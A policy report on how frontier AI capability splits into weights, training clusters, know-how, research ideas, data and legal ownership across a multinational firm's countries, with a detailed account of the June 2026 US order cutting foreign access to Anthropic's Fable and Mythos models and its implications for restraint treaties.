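# The parts of frontier AI capability in a multinational firm, and where each is held

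## What is frontier AI capability made of, and why does it matter where each part sits?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Unlike older systems that did one job, a general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer chemistry questions. Only a few companies build such models, and the larger ones spread their people, machines and legal paperwork across several countries.

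Suppose a team in London designs a new model. Their employer, a US company incorporated in Delaware, trains it on a large group of chips in Texas and runs it for European customers on servers in Frankfurt. Which country has frontier AI? Britain has the people who worked out how to build the model, the United States has the training chips and the owner, and Germany has a working copy. Any of the three governments could claim the model as a national achievement, or disown it if it became a liability.

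Several researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit or forgo the development of frontier AI. A government that signed one would need to know whether a foreign firm's office on its soil put it in breach. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is close to such a case, because its headquarters are in London and its parent company is in California. A useful answer requires looking at how a company makes a model, rather than treating frontier AI as a single object.

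### From data to a working model

The stages overlap in practice but have an order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote at the request of governments, starts with data. Developers gather enormous numbers of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from.

Pretraining comes next and takes the most computation. The model is a network of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a strength, a number called a weight. The developer feeds in billions or trillions of examples, and whenever the model gets something wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the error less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP)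 used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts it at about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. Costs have risen with compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion, and the computing cluster used for it $5.7 billion.

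Pretraining uses or produces most of the six parts of frontier capability. The training cluster does the computation on the data. Research ideas determine the network's design and the recipe for training it, while the team's know-how keeps a very expensive run from going wrong partway through. The run produces a set of weights.

A pretrained model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training has traditionally needed less computing and far more human labour than pretraining, and it uses different data, such as worked answers from specialists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger training runs, but since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly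 from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used.

During inference, the company copies the model's weights to servers and runs them to answer users' requests. Inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, as Abecassis and colleagues observe, while training costs don't depend on where users live. This largely explains why a firm would train a model once in Texas and serve Europe from Frankfurt.

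Before a training run begins, contracts with staff, cloud providers and data suppliers usually settle who will legally own the resulting model. The parent company can hold those rights in a country where nobody worked on the model.

### The six parts

Model weights are stored as a file. Anyone who has the file, the right software and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original intact. A firm can at least keep the file on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, treats this ability to confine the file as the main difference between protecting weights and protecting ideas. Once a copy has leaked, an outsider can hardly tell how many copies exist or where they are. Developers can also get partly around the protection through distillation, which means training one model on the answers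 of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because the method needs a stronger model to imitate, it helps followers catch up but does not directly advance the frontier.

A training cluster consists of thousands of AI chips wired to work as one machine, in a building that may draw as much power as a city. Nobody can copy a cluster without buying more chips, or move one without transporting the hardware. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, a figure that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses to work out how much notice a state should give before it leaves a treaty. Clusters are also the part that outsiders can see. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls chips and data centres the only input to AI research with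 a notable physical footprint. However, a researcher can log in to a cluster from another continent, and satellites would not detect this.

Pretraining know-how is the practical skill of making a large run work, such as spotting early that something has gone wrong or judging which shortcuts will still work at full size. Much of it exists only in the heads of the people who have done it, so it moves when they do, and others learn it slowly, mostly by working beside them. Outsiders can see little more than who has hired whom. The group is small, though. Scher guesses that the researchers relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands. There is some sign that money and computing hardware cannot replace them. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta, with plenty of chips and data, appears to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading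 researchers. But this is an outside impression of one company, and a firm can struggle for many reasons.

Research ideas are methods that improve a model or cut its cost, and that someone can state in words, formulas or code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights" and count know-how among them. This report treats know-how separately because an idea can cross a border in one conversation, while a skill usually cannot. The experts at RAND's workshop thought that something as important as the transformer, the network design behind most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Some ideas can't be detected in the finished product, but others are obvious to any user, such as having a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, and competitors can start reconstructing those at once. Together, ideas matter a great deal. From 2012 to 2023,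 better methods halved the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

Most of the data that frontier training needs is public on the internet. Abecassis and colleagues attribute the expense to expert labelling and annotation, which companies generally commission and keep to themselves. Both kinds of data can be copied as easily as any other file. Developers disclose their training data patchily, so outsiders know little about what a given firm has used.

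Legal ownership of intellectual property is the right to use, license, sell or withhold the other parts, through patents, copyright and trade secrets. A firm can transfer the rights to a model from one country to another in an afternoon by signing an agreement, without moving any engineers or chips. Public registers list patents but not trade secrets.

The parts are much more useful together than separately, and they are useful for different things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish using a model from building one. A thief who steals a frontier model's weights can run it the same day. A stolen training method may be useful for several generations of models, but only if the thief also has the compute, data and engineers to apply it. One part can also partly make up for a shortage of another, since better ideas get more out of the same chips. A state without a large cluster is therefore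 at a disadvantage, but not entirely unable to compete.

### Home states, host states and offices

Eurostat's glossary entry *Multinational enterprise (MNE)* (2025) describes a company with its management headquarters in a home country and operations in other, host countries. For frontier AI, it matters where the parent company is incorporated as well as where it is managed, so the home state is the country where the parent is both incorporated and run. A host state is any country where the firm has an office or subsidiary but not its headquarters. In the example, the United States is the home state, and Britain and Germany are host states.

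An overseas office can legally be either a branch or a subsidiary. A branch has no separate legal existence. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as an unincorporated enterprise that belongs fully to a parent abroad. A subsidiary is a separate company under the host state's law, and the foreign parent controls it through its shares. UNCTAD's *Definitions and Sources*, the UN trade body's guide to its statistics, gives 10% of the shares or votes as the normal threshold for control. A company registered in the host state and staffed by its citizens can therefore take its instructions from abroad.

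### Four ways of holding something

The word "has" in "Britain has frontier AI" can mean several things. In a restaurant chain with a famous sauce, for example, a branch with a tub of the sauce in its fridge possesses it. A branch that must order every portion from the central kitchen has access to it for as long as the kitchen keeps supplying it. The company legally owns the recipe, even if none of its directors can make the sauce. A chef who has made the sauce for years could recreate it in a new kitchen after the chain had closed, provided she could buy the ingredients.

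The same four relations apply to AI: possessing a part, having access to it, owning it in law, and being able to rebuild it without the parent. One often holds without the others. The London researcher who logs in to the Texas cluster only has access to it. She may know enough to redo her work for someone else, although her employer owns the code she wrote. The following sections examine these four relations for each of the six parts.

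### Why a state might promise restraint

A restraint pledge is a state's promise, in a treaty or otherwise, not to develop frontier AI. Proposals differ in how much they would restrict. Finke starts from a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, but concedes that a cap alone would not halt progress, because better data and methods would keep improving models under it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, addresses this problem by restricting research as well as chips.

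Safety is one reason to sign an agreement restricting frontier AI, since a state may want nobody to build a system that could endanger everyone. But a government that gives up a powerful technology will usually want something in return. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes this exchange as three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and computing from non-members who might undercut the other two commitments. The shared benefits compensate for the restrictions, and might be subsidised access to models, inference capacity set aside for a country, or cash. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists sharing AI resources as a way to draw in states that are not at the forefront, and Belfield's inducement is the right to import the most advanced chips.

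The argument made by Abecassis and colleagues gives a state reason to be careful about this promise, even if it could never build a frontier model by itself. They argue that countries without frontier AI must choose between falling behind and depending on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can degrade or cut off. They propose that middle-sized powers instead pool their chips, data and talent to build a model together. A state that had signed away frontier development would have given up that option in return for access that might not last. Whether the bargain is a good one depends largely on how securely the state would hold what it received.

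Benefits that are more secure for the state receiving them also leave everyone else less protected if that state changes its mind. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Access leaves the weights with the firm, so the supplier can end it at short notice. Chips and weights are harder to take back, so O'Keefe worries that a state could collect them, break its promise and keep them. Clare and colleagues add that a formal exchange could be unnecessary if open models and falling prices spread the benefits anyway.

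Most proposals of this kind draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and judged nuclear models to be dominant among proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. The main model is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help in obtaining it, and the nuclear powers undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. Finke argues that states accepted such unusually intrusive inspections because they believed strongly that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and governments do not yet agree in that way about AI. Hatz also records the objections that software is hard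 to detect and that private firms do most of the work on AI. A less familiar difference is that the treaty's inspections cover nuclear material on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, and for an ordinary national reactor one government has all three. The London researchers work on British territory and under British law, but their American parent controls the cluster and the weights.

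## Where are the model weights, and who can cut off access to them?

The weights are the easiest of the six parts to move in working form, because the finished result of the training run fits in a file.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, which a 10-gigabit line, ordinary equipment in a data centre, could send in about 13 minutes at full speed.

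Developers often store each weight in two bytes, which doubles the time to about 27 minutes. The makers of the leading closed models don't disclose how large the models are, but even a ten-terabyte file would transfer in a little over two hours on the same connection. On a 100-megabit home connection, the one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours. A security team might notice a transfer that slow, but it would still take far less time than building a data centre.

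To run the file, the recipient needs chips with enough memory to hold all the weights, which normally stay there while the model works. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, can just hold a terabyte and fit in a single server, though a firm with millions of users needs a great many servers. The recipient also needs serving software, available in free versions, to spread the model across the chips and send it requests. Finally, the recipient needs the model's design, which specifies how the network combines the numbers in the file. A thief would have to copy the design too, but it takes up little space, and much of it can often be worked out from the labels and layout inside the weights file.

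Security researchers worried about weights early because someone who copies the file has nearly copied the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study that came before the one on research ideas, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights and set out five levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. They advised developers to gather all copies onto a few closely watched systems and to give fewer people access. A firm that wants customers all over the world has a commercial reason to spread copies out, because local users wait less when the model runs nearby, but each new location adds a copy to guard.

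### Remote staff, foreign servers and customers' own machines

A researcher in a London office usually works on a model over a network connection to servers in an American data centre. She may be able to do much more than a customer can, including running experiments that read or alter the weights, but the weights need not leave the data centre for that. The parent company issues her login and can cancel it. Her office has no copy of the weights and could not run the model alone.

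When a model runs in a foreign cloud region, a copy of its weights is stored abroad. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and a German customer may want its requests to stay in the Frankfurt region for speed or data protection. Amazon's user guide to Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers, has described the arrangement. In each region, Amazon keeps a separate account for each developer, copies the developer's software into it and runs it there. An Amazon team owns and operates the account, and the developer has no access to it. Amazon, an American company, therefore holds the copy of a Claude model that Bedrock runs in Frankfurt. Staff at a German office of Anthropic, the San Francisco firm that makes Claude, could not start it up or take it away.

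A cloud company can also list a model in its catalogue without having a copy on its own machines. When Microsoft began offering Claude through its Foundry service in late 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handled access and billing.

Some customers, including governments, want to run the model on their own premises. Google began offering its Gemini models this way in 2025, including at sites with no internet connection. The customer then has the machines that hold the weights, though Google's own office in that country would still have no copy. The chips keep their memory encrypted while they work, which is meant to let the customer use the model without reading or copying the weights, and to prevent Google from reading the customer's questions. If Google withdrew, an isolated customer could probably keep using the model for a while, because Google would have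 no connection through which to switch it off. But the customer would get no updates or repairs, and the software might stop working when a licence ran out.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did, nobody can cut off access to them. Any office or government with enough chips can run the model without the developer's help, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### The order of 12 June 2026

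On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity work.

That Friday the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House called at about 1 pm Washington time and demanded that Anthropic disable the models within about 90 minutes. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was.

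Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, but did not ban them outright. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, with penalties for breaking it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) added that this included the company's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's essay on the letter, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, explains that the export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation incorporated elsewhere. The requirement applies inside the country because handing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as shipping it to that person's home country, which is known as a "deemed export".

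This is also why Americans lost the models. Online companies often block users by country, and Anthropic could have tried that if the order had stopped at the US border. But it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. Many customers would also have struggled to sort their own users by nationality. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone and left its older ones running. The letter arrived at 10:21 on Friday night, London time, and Kahn (2026) was reporting the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* about seven hours later.

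Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order. The White House's explanation was that Anthropic had let a foreign organisation with direct links to China's ruling party use Mythos. An official told Axios on the night of the order that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thought export controls were poorly suited to that purpose. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), she pointed out that the controls also stopped allied governments from using the models for cyber defence, just when those governments were supposed to be doing so. The European Commission had only recently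 gained access.

### Was using the model an export?

The lawyer Brian Egan discussed the order in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* before its text was public. He thought the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. Egan therefore saw nothing new in the type of letter, but its breadth was unprecedented, because Commerce had barred every foreign national in the world from a product with no previous export restrictions.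 He urged the department to explain publicly what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other companies' models could expect the same.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Egan had been right about the act and the type of letter, but Lutnick had relied on a different danger. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

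A harder problem for the government was whether using a model remotely counts as receiving an export at all. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be needed if it already had that power. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a Fable user never sees the weights, design or source code. Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could distill the model by questioning it enough times to train its own on the answers. The essay responds that engineers can also work back, laboriously, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs.

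The same essay concedes that access to the weights probably would count as a release of technology. On that reading, an employee who works directly with the weights is in a different legal position from a colleague who only prompts the model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later.

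### The return, in two steps

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The approved organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the original order for four more days. During that time, Anthropic's foreign researchers could use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence, but still needed one for Fable, the version built for the public.

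On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic said it would restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as it could. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos for its wider group of Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

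S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch". For a government considering a restraint pledge in return for access to American models, the speed of the cutoff matters more than its length. One department cut off every foreign country's access in an evening, then restored it on conditions those countries had no part in setting.

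### What happened to staff in overseas offices

Anthropic has offices in several countries, including Britain and Japan, but neither its statements nor the main press reports describe what happened at those offices. The reports do not distinguish foreign employees by where they work. Nearly a week after the order, many staff still did not know why the government had acted, according to New York Times reporting carried by NDTV.

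Under the terms of the order, a British researcher could no longer legally use the two models without a licence, whether she worked in London or San Francisco, unless she was a lawful US resident. It is less clear whether an American in London could keep using them. Anthropic described the order entirely in terms of nationality, which would allow it, but the letter also covered sending the model outside the United States, so his location could matter as much as his nationality. Anthropic knew the nationality of its own staff, so it could have decided access for each of them individually, which it could not do for the public. It has not said whether it did.

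Older Claude models stayed available, so an overseas office could presumably keep using them. But an AI company's employees use its newest model as a tool as well as studying it, and the restriction could cover that use too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies generally about software that automatically passes prompts or code to a controlled model. If foreign employees, contractors or affiliates benefit from such software, the company may be making a deemed export even if none of them ever opens the model. An office that built its daily work around Fable would have had to check every automatic connection to it.

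On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, both in the United States and abroad. The overseas staff got Mythos back on the same day as foreign colleagues at headquarters, and got Fable back when everyone else did. Foreign employees had lost access because of their nationality, not because the government had singled out the overseas offices. A laboratory in California with many foreign researchers therefore faced much the same problem as one in London.

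### Copies that were already abroad

The order cut off use of the models. A licence requirement for exports and transfers applies when a model is moved or reaches a foreign person, so storing a file already on a server in Frankfurt does not trigger it. Anthropic did not mention deleting copies on foreign servers or bringing them home in either of its statements. It did not need to do so, because the public could not use any such copy once Anthropic and its cloud partners stopped answering requests.

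Every company that had to act was also American and willing to obey. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which it sells its models, are US companies under the same law. The shutdown therefore did not test what would happen if a German court ordered a cloud company's German subsidiary to keep a model running, or if a customer with a copy on its own premises refused to switch it off. A Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times said that the Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models during the freeze, but did not make clear whether these were Fable and Mythos or how they were running. If they were Fable and Mythos, the shutdown was less complete than "all users" suggests.

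The US government could order an American firm to delete its foreign copies of the weights, and the firm could probably do so on servers it or its partners control, but it would be hard to prove that no one had made another copy first. To recall weights from a customer's own machines, the firm would depend on encryption, an expiring licence or the customer's cooperation. Published weights cannot be recalled. The June episode is therefore good evidence about remote access but very little evidence about possession, which would matter most to a host state that wanted to keep using a model against the supplier's wishes.

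### Britain's testers in September and October

Britain faced the same dependence a few months later with unreleased models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, regularly tests frontier models before release and had worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials examine new models before the British testers did. The institute did not get Mythos from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg coverage cited in *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

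This time the government seems to have got its way with a request, without a licence rule, as it had in June when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests these models, so both governments had an interest in the outcome, and Britain has some bargaining power that most host states lack.

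Narayan said he was "very confident" that the testers would see the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's experts work for the British government, but they can test an unreleased American model only if the developer gives them access.

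## Where are the training clusters, and must an office have one nearby?

The five largest AI data centres known to outside researchers are all in the United States. An office abroad can still help train a model on them without any AI chips in its own country, because the people who direct a training run need only a network connection and permission to log in.

### How a training cluster differs from inference servers

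During pretraining, the developer splits each batch of examples among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the weights should change based on its share, and the chips then combine their results before starting on the next batch. Each round, called a step, usually takes seconds, and a long run has many thousands of them. A broken chip can leave all the others waiting, and so can a slow connection, so builders link the chips with a dedicated high-speed network.

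Breakdowns are routine in clusters this large. When Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Engineers regularly save the weights in files called checkpoints so that they can restart a run without losing much work.

Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, because one server or a small group can answer a user's request without waiting for machines in another building. The two often use the same chips, though, and a company can switch a well-connected site from one use to the other. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and data centres, OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training.

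Post-training also uses a lot of inference, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a great many answers for the developer to score. A government that allowed foreign firms to build "inference only" data centres might therefore end up hosting part of the training.

### Working on a distant cluster

Suppose a researcher in London wants to test a change to the training recipe. She edits the code and saves it to the firm's shared code store. Then she sends a request to the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which chips. She specifies how many chips she needs, for how long, and which version of the code and data to use. The scheduler checks her team's allowance, puts the job in a queue and starts it when enough chips are free. While it runs, she watches charts of the model's errors in her browser. If something looks wrong, she can stop the job, change a setting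 and restart from a checkpoint.

Very little data crosses the Atlantic when someone in London starts a training run. The request is a few kilobytes, and the training data and weights stay in storage beside the chips. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to reach Texas and return. That delay would badly slow the chips if they had to wait for it at every exchange, but it doesn't matter to a person supervising a job that lasts for weeks. Distance can even help, because somebody has to watch a large run around the clock, and 9 a.m. in London is 1 a.m. in San Francisco.

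A firm might still put some chips near an office, perhaps for small experiments, which need far less computing than a full training run, or because a customer's data may not leave the country. Neither reason requires a training cluster. A researcher depends much more on her login and her team's computing allowance than on nearby chips. If the parent company cut that allowance to zero, she could still read the code but could not run it at any useful scale.

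### Which countries and firms have the chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, compiled from satellite images, building permits and company statements. To compare sites with different chips, it expresses each site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and has about 1.5 million. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the hardware, has about a million. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has about 820,000, and Meta and Microsoft each have a site with about 770,000. The 99 sites in the database can draw a total of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

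Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, but Epoch sets a lower size threshold for sites elsewhere, so the database is more likely to have missed many smaller foreign data centres than a giant one.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. The Chinese share is the least certain because it is unclear how many chips have been smuggled in. Epoch's estimate of the number smuggled through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated their own Chinese figures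 as a lower bound for a similar reason.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. Many developers own very little, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch's middle estimates of what each developer was using in December 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The figure for DeepMind could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. Even so, DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was probably the world's second-largest user of frontier computing.

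National totals can hide this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large AI machines, found that Britain, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles as hosts, but cautioned that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers reach many of them through the cloud. Counting by model can misstate where the chips are. Poleg charts the computing used to train leading models by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Where a model belongs to more than one country, Poleg divides its computing equally between them, so half of an Anglo-American model's computing would count for Britain even if every chip was in the United States.

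### American firms' sites abroad

Some overseas sites are already running. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's records, lists a data centre in southern Norway where the American cloud company CoreWeave has 20,096 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to 50,773 of the older H100s. The site has probably been running since July 2025, and OpenAI is listed as a possible user, though that entry is marked as speculative. A larger site on the Indonesian island of Batam has 84,386 H100-equivalents in three buildings, and Oracle probably owns the chips. Oracle announced Batam as a region of its general cloud service, so customers could use it for either training or inference.

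Two larger sites were still under construction when Epoch last updated its entries. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* describes one in the far north of Norway, where Nscale, a British data-centre company, will probably own the chips and Microsoft will probably use them. A satellite image from July 2026 showed cooling equipment on the first building, but Epoch thought nothing was running yet. It expected the site to have 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. OpenAI was originally to be the main customer, but Datacenter Forum's *Nordic datacenter News* later carried the headline "Stargate Norway: OpenAI out, Microsoft in". OpenAI may still use the site as a customer of Microsoft.

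The other is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a one-gigawatt data centre as part of a five-gigawatt campus, with the Emirati company G42 leading a group of American partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 253,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by early 2028, but the newest satellite image behind those projections dates from November 2025. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Emirates are now replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites because Iran named it as a target. The capacity projected for 2028 may therefore no longer be at one site.

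Unfinished projects are common in the United States too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the American sites, found that a Texas site where OpenAI plans two gigawatts had no working capacity in spring 2026. The difference is that OpenAI already had a million H100-equivalents running at Abilene.

### How long a training run takes

Anyone can estimate how long a cluster needs for a run by dividing the total number of operations by the number the cluster completes each second. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Ten thousand H100s would then manage

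10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

A run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. A run of 10^24 would take about three days. Training GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26.

Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. That works out to about 35% of the chips' top speed, so the 40% assumption is slightly generous but close enough.

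CoreWeave's site in Norway can serve as a real example in place of the imaginary cluster. Its 50,773 H100-equivalents would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in 57 days or one of 10^24 in about 14 hours. The table applies the same calculation to other sites.

| Site | Status | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary cluster | – | 10,000 | 289 |
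| CoreWeave, Norway | Running | 50,773 | 57 |
| Oracle, Batam | Running | 84,386 | 34 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Expected December 2026 | 253,000 | 11 |
| Narvik, Norway | Expected end of 2026 | 265,000 | 11 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Running | 1,475,000 | 2 |

These times could be too long by a factor of two. The figure of 10^15 is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, in which case the Norwegian site would need about 29 days.

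These times could also be too short, because they assume that the chips work as one machine and do nothing else. Epoch's definition of a data centre does not require a network between its buildings. Batam's chips are of two types and spread across three buildings, so Oracle might struggle to use them all for one run. Even so, an existing site in Norway with less than a twenty-fifth of Colossus 2's computing power could probably train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in under two weeks.

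### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nscale and Nvidia in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. This meant it would consider renting the chips, but it did not promise to rent any.

The announcement named only one location, Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, giving energy costs and regulation as its reasons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) noted that the company was also cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing. Computer Weekly then found about 35 megawatts of existing data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park, but no planning application for more and no building work. In July, the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently not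 visited a key site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard on the land meant for a supercomputer.

In October, Microsoft pulled out of another Nscale project in Britain, a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that the site would not get grid power until the 2030s, although Nscale said it remained committed to the project. Microsoft had been the only publicly announced customer, according to Collins (2026) in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*.

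A list of announced sites from late 2025 would have included a good deal of computing power in Britain that did not exist a year later. OpenAI's researchers in London lost no computing power they had been using, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company still planned to expand the office.

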